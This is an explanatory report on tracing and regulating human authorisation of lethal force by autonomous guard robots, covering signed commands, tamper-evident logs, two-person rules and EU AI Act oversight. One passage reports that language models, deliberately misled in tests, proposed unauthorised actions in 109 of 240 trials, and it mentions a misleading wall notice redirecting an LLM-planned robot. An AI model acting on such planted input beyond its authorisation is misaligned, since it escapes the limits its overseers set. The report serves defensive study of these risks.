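# Individual responsibility for authorising high-force actions by autonomous robots

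## What it means to authorise a robot's highest level of force

An autonomous robot is a machine that can carry out a task without a person steering it. A few such robots carry weapons or can otherwise use force on people, and their owners often keep the most dangerous function locked until a human unlocks it. Unlocking it is a high-force authorisation, a human decision that lets the robot use its highest force level, either for one act or for a set time and place. If the robot then hurts the wrong person, the obvious person to blame is whoever gave the authorisation. How justified that blame is depends on exactly what they authorised, which differs a lot from one machine to the next.

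The Super aEgis II is a South Korean sentry gun. According to *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, the manufacturer DODAAM built it to detect people, question and warn them aloud, and shoot, without human help. Prospective buyers worried that it would make mistakes and asked for safeguards, so DODAAM added a mode in which a human has to enter a password to unlock the gun and give a manual command before it shoots. The company said every customer had chosen that mode. An older South Korean model, the SGR-A1, reportedly needed at least two people, an operator and a commander. The operator is the person at the controls, and the authorising official is a superior whose approval the rules require before the operator may act.

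### Force levels

The Super aEgis II gives a spoken warning before it shoots, and there are legal reasons for that order. In a working paper for the intergovernmental talks on autonomous weapons, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) pointed out that human rights law allows force in law enforcement only when it is absolutely necessary, proportionate and a last resort. A robot that could only shoot or do nothing could hardly comply. (The ICRC doubts that an autonomous weapon for use against people could comply at all.) A designer might therefore give the robot a scale of how much harm it may do, much like the scales police forces have for their officers. A force level is one step on that scale.

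Take an imaginary guard robot with four of them:

1. presence and voice
2. physical blocking, where it puts its body in someone's way
3. a less-lethal weapon, such as an irritant spray
4. potentially lethal force

These levels differ from the force limits in machine-safety rules, which engineers state in newtons, the unit of physical push, and use to prevent accidents. *CRAB-H* (2026), a proposed certification scheme for healthcare robots, would require a robot to stop by itself when it meets an unexpected force above 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a five-kilogram bag, and to react within 200 milliseconds. A sensor can check whether the robot does this, but not whether someone was right to enable level four. Even for the stopping requirement, the scheme's minimum of 20 test runs is thin evidence, because 20 runs without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of about 14%. A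 robot's level also doesn't determine whether it breaches a force limit. The guard robot could exceed 50 newtons at level one by rolling into somebody, while its bumpers would not register a bullet it fired at level four.

How much harm a robot may do is also separate from how much it does unaided. *ARC* (2026), a proposed permission scheme for working robots, rates autonomy from A0 (a person steers remotely) to A5 (open autonomy) and rates how intimately the robot touches people from C0 to C3. It then caps autonomy according to the type of contact. A robot that gives physical assistance can go no higher than A2, with a human supervising live, and one that takes part in clinical procedures can go no higher than A1. The scheme concerns care, but anyone who builds an armed robot faces the same trade-off. The worrying combination is force level four in a robot that picks its own targets, because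 a person still pulls the trigger when a level-four robot is steered remotely, and a fully autonomous robot at level one can do little but talk.

*ARC* also drops a robot one autonomy level automatically when it stops meeting its conditions. A similar rule would make sense for force. Nobody needs to approve a robot lowering its weapon, but people want a named person to be responsible when it moves to a higher level of force.

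A robot's autonomy can also change during a task. Reinmund, Salvini and colleagues (2024), in *Variable Autonomy through Responsible Robotics*, reviewed 42 papers on robots that shift between levels of autonomy, and asked who should be accountable if control shifts unexpectedly. One of their examples is a disaster-response robot that loses its network connection and has to do more by itself to finish the rescue. That is sensible for a rescue robot, but if an armed robot did the same, the operator would lose the ability to stop the gun just as the robot took over aiming it. According to SIPRI, Trophy, an Israeli system that shoots down missiles before they reach a tank, apparently shuts down instead when it is on an unmanned vehicle and loses contact with the remote operator.

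### One shot, ten minutes, or a standing rule

The narrowest authorisation covers one act against one target. The operator of Israel's Sentry Tech, another sentry gun, gets an alert that someone is in the zone, takes control, warns the person over the loudspeaker, watches the reaction and decides whether to fire. The operator sees the person before firing, and any injury follows the decision within seconds. The operator can still decide badly. Sentry guns recognise people chiefly by heat and movement and cannot tell a soldier from a civilian, so the operator has to make that judgement from a video picture.

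An operator may instead enable a force level for a set area, period and type of target, and the machine selects the particular target later. The Harpy, an Israeli drone that dives onto radar stations, works this way. Its users choose the area and launch it, and the drone finds the radar. A newer version can stay in the air for nine hours.

Enabling level four for ten minutes is a bigger decision than approving one shot, because the person has to judge in advance every shot the robot could take in that time. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), commanders who activate an autonomous weapon must make sure beforehand that every strike it might make would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as it is active, allowing for any changes they can reasonably foresee. That duty comes from the law of armed conflict, but the same reasoning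 applies to the guard robot.

Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) also argue in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* that an attack begins when the user activates the weapon, because from then on anyone in the area who fits its target profile is in danger, even if its sensors have not found them yet. On a rival reading, the attack begins only when the weapon detects or selects a target. If the attack begins at activation, enabling level four is already a use of force rather than preparation for one. The first reading seems to fit a ten-minute authorisation better, since the operator need make no later decision that could count as the attack.

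During those ten minutes the guard robot would be a lethal autonomous weapon system, meaning a weapon that identifies, selects and engages targets without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The ICRC explains that such a weapon matches what its sensors detect, such as heat or movement, against a general "target profile", and that it need not contain any AI, so landmines qualify.

Finally, someone can set the rules in advance and leave the robot to apply them. Sometimes this is necessary because a person could not respond in time. SIPRI counted 17 models of active protection system, the type Trophy belongs to, and all of them detect, select and shoot at incoming projectiles by themselves. A system that took 300 milliseconds to react could stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it was launched from at least 400 metres away. For the guard robot, a standing rule might be that level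 four is available against anyone who holds a gun and has ignored two warnings. If a security manager writes that rule in March, the robot might apply it in November to a person the manager has never seen, in a yard that may have changed since.

Boulanin and colleagues write that autonomy creates more distance in time, space and understanding between the human decision and its consequences. The distance is small for the single shot, larger for the ten-minute window and largest for the standing rule. In practice, these authorisations nest inside one another. A ten-minute authorisation always depends on a standing rule, because somebody must already have told the robot what counts as a target. The ICRC insists that the decision stays with humans, since a human always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack. That is a fair point, but several people usually make such decisions,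 and only one of them activates the weapon.

### In, on and out of the loop

Most discussions of armed robots describe the human's part with three phrases. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, give the usual definitions. A human is in the loop if the machine stops and waits for human input, on the loop if the machine works by itself while the human monitors it and can intervene, and out of the loop if the human cannot intervene. People often skip their warning that the phrases mean nothing until one names the task. For example, a toaster and a landmine both leave the human out of the loop once they are running.

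*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) restates the distinction in terms of causes. A person in the loop is a gate, because the process cannot produce its output without that person's contribution. A person on the loop is a switch, because the process runs to its end by default but the person can prevent or change the result. The paper points to an older scale of automation that treats the move from one to the other as just another increment. At level five the computer acts if the human approves, and at level six it gives the human a limited time to veto and then acts. The two might look almost alike on an operator's screen, where level five could show "Fire?" with a yes button and level six "Firing in ten seconds" with a no button. But if the operator faints before pressing either button, only the level-six robot fires.

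Someone who has to approve each action and clicks "approve" every time without thinking is fully in the loop in this causal sense, but oversees nothing. Baum and Laux think an attentive supervisor with a working switch may well give better protection.

Whether the guard robot's operator is in the loop or on the loop depends on which task is meant. If the task is unlocking level four, the operator is in the loop, and so is any official who must approve it. If the task is shooting this person now, the operator is on the loop at best, and only if there is time to see what the robot is about to do and stop it. A manufacturer could therefore truthfully advertise the robot as having a human in the loop, even if that human only approves unlocking level four and not each shot.

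The manager who wrote the standing rule is harder to classify. Under Scharre and Horowitz's definition, the manager is out of the loop when the robot fires. Baum and Laux would count the manager as on the loop in an "anticipatory" sense if the manager can inspect how the robot behaves and revise the rule, though they accept that this corrects only the process, not the individual shot. DODAAM uses "out of the loop" differently, for a mode in which nobody supervises the gun in real time. Because usage varies, it is safer to ask what a person could do, and when, than to rely on the label.

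### A bystander in the yard

Suppose intruders climb the fence one night. Operator A enables level four for ten minutes, with supervisor B's approval. The system records both names and the time. This makes A a named operator, meaning someone identified in a record made at the moment of authorisation, and B the authorising official. During the ten minutes, the robot chooses when to fire and at what target. In the seventh minute, it fires and injures a bystander.

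"Who is responsible?" runs together at least five questions:

1. Who gave the authorisation?
2. Did the authorisation cause the injury?
3. What did A know?
4. What could A still control?
5. Who is legally liable?

The stored record answers question 1. It does not answer the others.

Scholars divide responsibility along similar lines but disagree about the number of parts. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) distinguishes causal responsibility, the duties of a role, legal liability and moral responsibility. The Edinburgh Declaration, which *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) applies to military teams of humans and machines, adds the trustworthiness of the person or organisation. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) describes a framework with nine factors, including knowledge, foreseeability, capability and intent.

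If the robot could not have fired without A's command, A's authorisation is a cause of the injury, as are B's approval and the target profile that an engineer wrote. If the lock was faulty and the robot would have fired anyway, A's decision made no difference, even though the record still shows A's name. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on responsibility for safety-critical AI, treats causation as generally necessary for moral responsibility but not sufficient, so A may not be morally responsible even if the authorisation did cause the injury.

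One thing still missing is knowledge, which *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) treats as a separate condition. A may have checked every camera and seen an empty yard, or A may have known that the night shift would be crossing the yard in minute seven. The record and the chain of causes are identical in both cases, but most people would judge A very differently.

A stop button gives A control only if A can use it in time. A could have prevented the shot if the robot displayed its intended target for five seconds while A was watching, but not if it fired half a second after selecting a target. Baum and Laux make the same point about a self-driving car's emergency brake, which acts too fast for anyone to intervene. When the robot fires that quickly, A controls only the earlier decisions about whether to enable level four, for how long, and over what area. Philosophers speak of a responsibility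 gap when nobody knew enough or could have done enough to deserve blame.

Legal liability may fall on someone else. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* treats causation as necessary for legal liability, whereas *What's my role?* notes that a person can be vicariously responsible without having contributed to the harm, as an employer may be for an employee's actions. The bystander might therefore get compensation from a company whose directors played no part in the incident, while A, who turned the key, pays nothing. The applicable law also depends on whether the robot belongs to an army, a police force or a private security firm.

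## Technical means of tracing an authorisation to one person

The guard robot's record lists A as the operator who enabled level four and B as the official who approved it. How reliable those names are depends on how the system produced them. If the whole night shift knows A's password, A's name is weak evidence that A enabled level four, and if the security firm can edit the record afterwards, the name is hardly evidence at all. Computer scientists have had good tools for both problems for decades, but applying them to robots is newer, and much of that work still consists of proposals and small tests.

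*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) gives one of the more detailed designs. It is meant for robots that take their plans from a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, because a misleading notice on a wall might cause such a robot to deliver medicine to the wrong ward. The model can propose any action, but the robot acts only within a command that an authorised person has signed. Although the design wasn't made for weapons, it can be applied to force levels with little change.

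### From a person to a signature

Someone has to establish who A is before any cryptography is used. For example, a personnel officer might check A's passport and hand over a smart card. The card holds a private key, a long secret number that never leaves the chip. A matching public key goes into a certificate, which is the firm's signed statement that this key belongs to A. Cryptography does not protect this step, so if the officer gives A's card to somebody else, every signature that person makes with it will be traced to A.

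A then fills in a command with fixed fields, rather than typing "watch the yard tonight". Chepuri and Srivastava's version has 13 fields. Adapted to the guard robot, the important ones might be:

```
command:    0417
robot:      G-07
issuer:     A
force:      up to level 4
area:       north yard
valid:      02:14 to 02:24
approvals:  1 authorising official
nonce:      83920175
```

The nonce is a number that the system uses only once. Fixed fields matter because a signature on a vague sentence doesn't prove exactly what A agreed to. The system keeps the original sentence to help explain the command later, but only the fields control the robot.

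Signing relies on a hash function, H, which turns text of any length into a short string of fixed length. Nobody can feasibly find two texts that give the same string. If M is the command, sk_A is A's private key and pk_A is A's public key, then signing and checking look like this:

```
σ = Sign(sk_A, H(tag ‖ Encode(M)))

Verify(pk_A, H(tag ‖ Encode(M)), σ) = 1 if the signature is valid, otherwise 0
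```

Here σ is the signature and ‖ joins two pieces of text. Encode writes the fields in one standard form, so the same command always gives the same hash. The tag is a fixed label that stops anyone from passing off A's signature on another document as a robot command.

Anyone can run Verify, because pk_A is public, but only someone with A's card can produce σ. If somebody changes "level 3" to "level 4" in a signed command, Verify returns 0. A password like the one that unlocks the Super aEgis II is weaker evidence, because it shows that someone knew the password but isn't tied to the wording of any command.

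### What the robot checks

The robot runs through a list before it unlocks anything:

1. The certificate is valid and the signature matches the command.
2. The command has not expired, and nobody has revoked it or used it up.
3. The command names this robot and not another one.
4. The action falls within the permitted force level and area.
5. Every official who has to approve has done so.

The robot requests any missing approval and refuses the action if anything else is wrong. The action must also pass a separate physical safety check.

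The lock makes the record informative. If level four stays locked without A's signature, a level-four shot implies that the robot received that signature, provided the lock works. A log kept by an unconnected program would not support that inference.

The second check prevents someone from reusing a cancelled command. Suppose A enables level four with command 0417 at 02:14, sees a colleague in the yard and cancels at 02:16. Someone who has recorded the command could send it again at 02:18, when the signature would still be genuine and the ten minutes would not be over. The robot therefore has to keep a record that A cancelled the command. As Chepuri and Srivastava point out, a robot that restarts from an old backup may lose that record and accept the command.

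The researchers built a prototype of about 1,800 lines of code. It blocked eleven hand-made unauthorised actions, including a replayed command, a command for a different robot and one with too few approvals, and it let through all seven legitimate actions. The researchers then tried to mislead two language models in 240 trials. The models proposed an unauthorised action in 109 trials, and the prototype blocked every one. The tests ran only in software, without a robot or a full simulator, so nobody yet knows how the design performs with bad sensors and slow networks.

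The most instructive result came from an early test in which the researchers forgot to write into the command that the robot could return to base only when its battery was low. The robot's proposal to return passed because the signed command allowed it. An armed robot would likewise follow a command whose writer forgot to exclude the night shift's path across the yard.

Chepuri and Srivastava also allow the signer to be software, such as a hospital's task-management service. That is fine for delivering medicine, but a rule for high-force authorisation would have to require that each key belong to a human being. Otherwise, a valid signature might be traced only to a scheduling program.

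### A log in which changes show

The signed command proves what A asked for. Investigators also need to know what happened next, and in what order. An audit log is an automatic, time-stamped record of commands, approvals and machine actions, and a hash chain makes later changes to it visible. Each entry's hash covers the hash of the entry before:

```
L_i = H(L_(i−1) ‖ command number ‖ i ‖ action ‖ state ‖ time ‖ decision ‖ evidence)
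```

L_i is the hash of entry i. "State" means the condition of the robot and its surroundings, and "evidence" is a hash of supporting data, such as the reason for accepting or refusing the action.

The guard robot's log for that night might look like the table below. The hashes are invented and only four characters long, though real ones commonly have 64.

| i | Time | Entry | Previous hash | This entry's hash |
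|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02:13:10 | A signs command 0417: level 4, north yard, 02:14 to 02:24 | 0000 | a41c |
| 2 | 02:13:45 | B signs an approval of command 0417 | a41c | 59e2 |
| 3 | 02:14:00 | G-07 accepts both signatures and enables level 4 | 59e2 | d07b |
| 4 | 02:20:31 | G-07 fires at a target in the north yard | d07b | 3b96 |
| 5 | 02:20:34 | A presses stop and G-07 drops to level 1 | 3b96 | e81d |

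Suppose someone at the security firm wants to shift the blame to the manufacturer. They change "north yard" to "car park" in entry 4, so that the robot seems to have fired outside its permitted area. This changes the hash of entry 4 to 77c0, but entry 5 still contains the original hash, 3b96. Anyone who recomputes the chain will find that entries 1 to 3 are intact and that the link between entries 4 and 5 is broken.

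A competent forger would also recompute entry 5. The log would then end in 92fa instead of e81d, and every link would be valid again. Only a copy of e81d outside the firm's control would expose the change. Chepuri and Srivastava therefore have the system sign the latest hash at intervals or deposit it with a separate trusted service. Entries made since the last deposit can still be tampered with, so they suggest that a high-risk system could deposit a hash after every privileged action. Enabling level four and firing would surely both count as privileged actions.

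Entry 1 is harder to forge because it contains A's signature. A could collude and sign a new version, but B's approval covers the old version, so B would have to collude too.

A hash chain cannot reveal that an event was never logged. If the robot fires and its software fails to log the shot, the remaining entries still link correctly. The proof that the log reveals tampering assumes that the software writes truthful entries.

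### Two keys

The simplest way to add B is a second signature on the same command, made with B's own card. Chepuri and Srivastava let the number of approvals grow with the risk of the action, which they call ρ:

```
approvals needed = 1   if ρ < τ1
                   2   if τ1 ≤ ρ < τ2
                   t   if ρ ≥ τ2
```

The organisation sets the cut-offs τ1 and τ2. Each approval should cover only the exact command, so a supervisor's permission for a robot to enter one restricted room does not extend to other restricted rooms.

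One proposal for the riskiest actions is a threshold signature. The system splits one private key into n shares and gives each to a different official. Any t officials can produce a valid signature together, but fewer cannot. If the threshold is three of five, the firm can still authorise an action when two officials are ill, and a thief who steals two shares cannot produce a signature.

Threshold signing is good for security but makes tracing harder. The robot checks the signature against one public key for the whole group, and in many such schemes the signature looks the same whichever three officials took part. Chepuri and Srivastava's software therefore records separately who approved, so investigators rely on that log rather than the signature for the names. Separate signatures from A and B seem better for holding individuals responsible.

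Nuclear weapons are the obvious precedent. According to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the US Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear weapons, the most important procedural safeguard is the two-person rule. At least two vetted people who know the task must be present whenever anyone has authorised access to a weapon, and each must be able to detect a wrong or unauthorised act by the other. A US Air Force instruction adds that detection must be prompt, and sets up "no-lone zones" where nobody may work alone. The layout of missile silos also makes a second person physically necessary. *Two-man rule*, from The President and the Bomb, describes two launch keys that are too far apart for one person to turn both in the time allowed.

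A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from arming or launching a weapon without the right code. Crews of land-based missiles also need a launch code from outside, so two crew members who agree to start a war on their own still cannot launch without it.

The competence requirement is the part robot designers could most easily miss. If B approves A's command by phone without seeing the camera feeds, the robot receives two valid signatures, but only one person has properly assessed the command. A technical system that requires two keys can't easily ensure that B was in a position to notice a mistake.

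The nuclear two-person rule also doesn't cover the decision to use the weapon, which belongs to the President alone. The procedures further down the chain of command ensure that an order is genuine and that nobody acts without one. B's role in the guard-robot example is less clear. B might be sharing the decision to enable level four, or only confirming that A is on duty and that the command came from A. The signature would look the same in both cases, so the command should state what B is approving. Otherwise, B could easily claim after the shooting to have confirmed only those two facts, and perhaps truthfully.

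### Switches on factory robots

Factories have long limited who can put a dangerous machine into a dangerous state, mostly without cryptography. *ISO 10218-1:2025*, the American National Standards Institute's summary of the current safety standard for industrial robots, explains that a robot's mode selector should lock in each position, as a switch with a removable key does. A worker who has put the robot into slow manual mode can pocket the key so that nobody else can switch it back to automatic. Manufacturers may instead restrict certain functions by another method, such as access codes.

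An enabling device, by contrast, is usually a switch on the handheld controller that the worker has to keep half-pressed while the robot moves. If the worker lets go or clenches in panic, the robot stops. iTeh Standards' *Robotics — Safety requirements*, a catalogue entry for the same standard, lists enabling functions among the standard's requirements. According to the equipment maker IDEC, the companion standard for complete robot installations has new sections on cybersecurity and on local, remote and "single point-of-control" operation. Single-point control means that only one control station can start the robot at a time, which would help investigators rule out a command from elsewhere.

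Key-operated selectors and access codes narrow down who could have acted, but anyone holding the key can turn the selector. ANSI describes how the selector must lock and what each position must do, but does not mention a duty to record who turned it. Access codes could identify people if each worker had a different code and the robot logged it. A single code shared by the whole shift would also restrict the function, but it would not show who used it.

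The guard robot would probably fall outside the standard, because its publisher, ISO (2025), excludes robots for law enforcement and the military, as well as service robots in places open to the public. The enabling device would still suit an armed robot well. A would have to keep holding the switch, instead of enabling level four for ten minutes and turning to another screen, and the robot would drop to a lower level if A fainted or walked off. A log of the switch would show that somebody was still holding it in the seventh minute, but not whether that person was A or whether A was looking.

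### Event recorders

In 2017, the robot ethics researchers Alan Winfield (Bristol) and Marina Jirotka (Oxford) proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box", similar to the flight data recorder that investigators look for after an aircraft crash. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) describes an early version that would also store the internal steps of a robot's ethical reasoning, but notes that researchers still had to work out which data to keep and how to protect privacy.

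Winfield, van Maris and colleagues turned the idea into a draft standard in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022). The box receives data about the robot's sensors, movements and decisions but cannot send anything back. Unlike Chepuri and Srivastava's lock, it therefore can't block a command, and it only helps after the robot has acted.

The draft requires each box to hold exactly one record with the name and contact details of the person responsible for the robot. That record describes the robot rather than each command, so on the guard robot it would probably name the security manager, whether A or anyone else was on shift. A field for the robot's operator is optional, and in the worked example it contains the name of a laboratory. The box can also store typed commands, but it has no field for who typed them.

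Two other features make the draft unsuitable for proving who authorised force. Its checksum is not cryptographic, so it detects accidental damage but not edits by someone who recalculates the checksum. The box also overwrites its oldest records when full. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) notes that aircraft recorders typically keep 17 to 25 hours of data, and car recorders as little as 30 seconds. A guard robot with a 30-second memory would have erased A's authorisation long before it fired in the seventh minute. However, the draft is for companion robots and similar robots, where the usual question is why the robot did something, not who gave it permission.

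The IEEE (2022), an engineers' association that also writes technical standards, has since published one on transparency, IEEE 7001. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, explain the draft version. It grades a system from 0 to 5 for each of five audiences, such as users, safety certifiers and accident investigators. In their summary, the levels for investigators are:

| Level | What a robot must provide |
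|---|---|
| 1 | A recording of the situation around it before and during an accident |
| 2 | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and movements |
| 3 | The same in a standard format, plus high-level decisions |
| 4 | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | Tools for visualising the log |

The log includes user commands from level 2 upwards, but no level in this summary requires a record of who gave them. One of the worked examples, a vacuum-cleaning robot for hospitals, reaches level 3 without recording any personal data. That is an advantage in a vacuum cleaner, but A's name is personal data, so the log of an armed robot with the same policy would be useless for tracing an authorisation to A. A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for a single audience. For users, level 1 requires only a manual, though Winfield and colleagues say it would be misleading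 to call a system compliant without giving its level for each audience.

The *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022), a collection of engineering practices, comes closer to a means of tracing an authorisation to one person. It recommends that an ethical black box record the behaviour of the system and its operator, along with the time and location.

Winfield and Jirotka's group has tried out the black box in staged accidents. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a scenario that volunteers acted out in a warehouse setting. "Paul", who wears a powered suit that strengthens his arms, scuffles with his supervisor "Mike", who falls and hurts his back. Later Paul goes back to work alone and a box falls on his face. Two volunteer investigators, who did not know the script, interviewed everyone and examined the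 log, which held 12 readings per second.

When the box fell, all the readings in the log dropped to zero, which showed clearly that the suit had lost power (the organisers had disconnected it). In the scuffle, Mike claimed that Paul had pushed him, and Paul denied it. The log showed no movement of the suit's arms at the time, which supported Paul's account, but a fault had prevented it from recording the muscle-activity sensors. The investigators could not confidently decide whose account was right.

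This was one staged accident, so it is weak evidence about how well such recorders work. Still, the question the log left open was about a person's conduct. Complete data would have helped, but even a clear burst of muscle activity could have come from a shove or from a man trying to keep his balance. The recorder also sent its data by Bluetooth to a laptop, which stored them in an ordinary spreadsheet-type file. That was adequate for an experiment, but in a real dispute either side's lawyer would ask who had access to the laptop.

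### Permission for a robot, a task and a site

The signed command covers ten minutes of one night. Somebody must already have decided that this robot could guard this yard, and *ARC*, the permission scheme of September 2026, deals with that decision. Each authorisation record applies to one robot, one class of task and one site, so the same robot would need another record for the warehouse next door. The "site operator" (the organisation running the premises, not the person at the controls) applies for the record together with a named responsible person.

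The scheme grants provisional permission first, and full permission only after the robot has performed well enough under supervision. In its example, a robot that delivers meals in a care home must complete at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, or one in 400 hours. If something unexpected happens, the robot must secure whatever it is holding, announce the problem, withdraw to a safe place, notify the responsible person and wait for a human. An injury that needs treatment automatically revokes the permission.

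The named person thus has real duties, but the sample record for the care-home robot has no field for the name, only for autonomy levels, hours, interventions and incidents. Adding a name would be easy, and for an armed robot it would be the most important entry. *ARC* does suggest anchoring signed assessments on a public blockchain, which it says can show when a document existed and that nobody has altered it, but not that the assessor was competent.

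*ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a follow-up draft, separates the raw log, which nobody may alter, from the robot's current permission, which the organisation may revise. If the firm revokes the guard robot's permission the morning after the shooting, investigators still need to see that it was valid at 02:20.

Both papers are proposals, and no regulator has adopted the scheme. Its numbers are informed guesses that nobody has validated. The scheme would complement signed commands rather than replace them, because the manager who vouched for the robot in March may not be the person who enabled level four in November.

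### Where the trail breaks

Shared logins are probably the most common weakness. If an operator leaves their smart card in the console to speed up shift changes, the log will record that operator as on duty all night, with valid signatures. A PIN helps until people share it, and a fingerprint reader helps more. A cheap additional measure is to make the same card open the front door and pay for lunch, so that nobody wants to lend it out.

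If the radio link fails, A may be unable to stop an action that A authorised. Chepuri and Srivastava's system blocks all but a few emergency actions, such as stopping, releasing a dangerous grip or returning to a safe position, when it cannot complete its checks. But a robot that needs no further approval could carry on without the link. If it accepted A's command at 02:14 and the link failed at 02:17, it could keep acting until the command expired at 02:24, with A's name still on the authorisation. The command should therefore require a working link, and the log should record when the link was up. The optional Wi-Fi status field in the draft black-box standard would be enough for this record. While the link is down, the robot also cannot deposit its latest hash with an outside party.

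Clock errors can change who appears to be at fault. In the log above, the robot fired at 02:20:31 and A pressed stop at 02:20:34, three seconds too late. Suppose the first time came from the robot's clock and the second from A's console, which was five seconds fast. In that case, A pressed stop two seconds before the shot, and the robot ignored the command or received it late. The hash chain can't reveal this error, because it preserves only the order in which entries reached the log. The black-box draft provides a separate field for the robot's own time in case it differs from the recorder's. Chepuri and Srivastava assume a clock that everyone can trust. Their expiry times also depend on it, so a robot whose clock is four minutes slow would keep level four enabled until 02:28.

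The security firm that holds the log may also have to pay for the injury. A hash deposited elsewhere will expose a doctored log but can't restore a deleted one, so an outside party needs a full copy, preferably encrypted. IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* reports that after driverless-car accidents, companies in many instances gave investigators the recorder data voluntarily, and that the data showed what had gone wrong but not why. Legal logging duties, such as those in the EU AI Act and in some proposals for police robots, may make investigators less dependent on goodwill for certain machines.

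None of these records shows what A saw. A recorder that follows the black-box draft can store pictures from the robot's camera, but A's screen may have shown a different camera, a picture two seconds old or a red box labelled "intruder" around a colleague. The system could save each image it displays and include its hash in the log's evidence field. Investigators would then know what was on the screen, though not whether A looked at it. Worse, the screen could show "level 3" while the console sent "level 4" to the card for signing, so that A was deceived into giving a valid signature. A card reader with its own small display would make this harder.

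Even a perfect system proves only that someone used A's key to sign this command at about this time. Chepuri and Srivastava accept that an authorised person can sign a harmful command and that cryptography can't be used to judge the decision. The signature can't show that A understood what ten minutes at level four could involve, or that A was free to refuse. It is the same whether A thought the decision over, was too tired to read the screen or was threatened by an intruder. Some burglar alarms accept a duress code that appears to switch them off while silently calling for help, and a weapons console could have one too. This would help if an intruder threatened A, but not if A was under pressure from a supervisor who expects every request to be approved.

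## Human oversight of robots that use force under the EU AI Act

European lawmakers tried to make sure that people in A's position understand the machine and are free to overrule it when they passed the EU AI Act, a 2024 regulation. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" AI systems. One of those duties is human oversight, which means that people must be able to watch, override and stop the system effectively. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a second law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows the amended text.

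Most armed robots probably fall outside the Act's high-risk category, for reasons that have little to do with how dangerous they are. This section still covers the duties for high-risk systems, because some guard robots would have to meet them and because they are a detailed attempt to define oversight in law. If the guard robot is high-risk, its manufacturer is the provider, because it develops the robot and sells it under its own name. The security firm is the deployer, because it uses the robot under its own authority. A and B are neither, because they only work for the deployer.

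### What the person overseeing the robot must be able to do

Article 14 mostly concerns design. The provider must build the robot so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, through features of the robot or through measures that the provider specifies and the deployer carries out. These measures must match the risks, the robot's autonomy and the setting. The European Commission's *Article 14* lists five abilities that the people in charge of oversight must have, "as appropriate and proportionate".

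The people overseeing the robot must be able to understand what it can and can't do, and to monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour. They would need to know, for example, that it detects heat and movement but can't tell a burglar from a colleague taking a short cut. Article 13 helps by requiring the instructions for use to describe the robot's accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances in which it becomes dangerous.

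They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The provider has to help A remember this tendency, but doesn't have to show that A resists it. A warning on the screen might be enough, even if it doesn't change A's behaviour. Experiments on automation bias are a better guide than the Act to whether it would.

The overseer must also be able to interpret the robot's output correctly. If the robot draws a red box labelled "intruder" around someone, the overseer needs to know whether it has recognised a banned person's face or only detected something warm in a yard that should be empty.

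The next power is to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Nobody can reverse a gunshot, so A can only leave level four locked or overrule the robot's choice of target before it fires.

Finally, A must be able to intervene or to interrupt the robot with a stop button or something similar, and the robot must come to a halt in a safe state. Article 14 sets no reaction time, so a robot could have a working button but fire too fast for A to press it in time. The word "effectively" presumably rules out such a design, but no court has ruled on this because the duty doesn't apply yet. In a safe state, the gun should clearly be locked, and the robot should not, for example, be blocking a fire exit.

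None of the five abilities involves approving force in advance, so a person on the loop satisfies the list. The robot could therefore move to level four by itself, as long as A could stop it in time. A regulator might reasonably argue that, under Article 14, only prior approval matches the risk of lethal force. The provider could dispute this reading, since the article nowhere requires a high-force authorisation.

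### Competence and authority

A well-designed console is of little use if the firm assigns it to someone who isn't qualified to operate it. Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support.

Authority may be the hardest of these to provide. A rule that A needs B's approval to enable level four fits Article 26(2) well, but requiring B's approval to press stop does not, nor does an unwritten rule that operators who press stop too often lose their shifts. Support presumably includes enough staff, but the Act sets no limit on how many robots one person may oversee. Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, and a firm that wants one operator for twelve robots will very likely rely on it.

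The Digital Omnibus did not change this duty but weakened a related one. Article 4, on "AI literacy", used to require providers and deployers of any AI system to ensure, as best they could, that their staff knew enough about it. They now have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A firm with an incompetent operator therefore still breaches the Act if the robot is high-risk, but otherwise it can comply by providing training, such as a video.

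Article 26 does not require the firm to record who was in charge of oversight on a given night, though a sensible firm would keep a roster to prove that it had assigned someone. Public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most of the systems in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. The assessment covers how long and how often they intend to use the system and how they will implement oversight, but it need not name anyone.

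If the robot seriously injures or kills someone, the firm must immediately tell the provider, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. This lets investigators start early, though their findings depend largely on the logs.

### Logs without names

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The European Commission's *Article 12* gives three purposes for the log: identifying situations in which the system becomes a risk or is substantially modified, helping the provider monitor the system after sale, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. These purposes do not include finding out who gave a command, so the guard robot could arguably comply with a log that contains two entries, "level 4 enabled, 02:14" and "shot fired, 02:20", and does not mention A.

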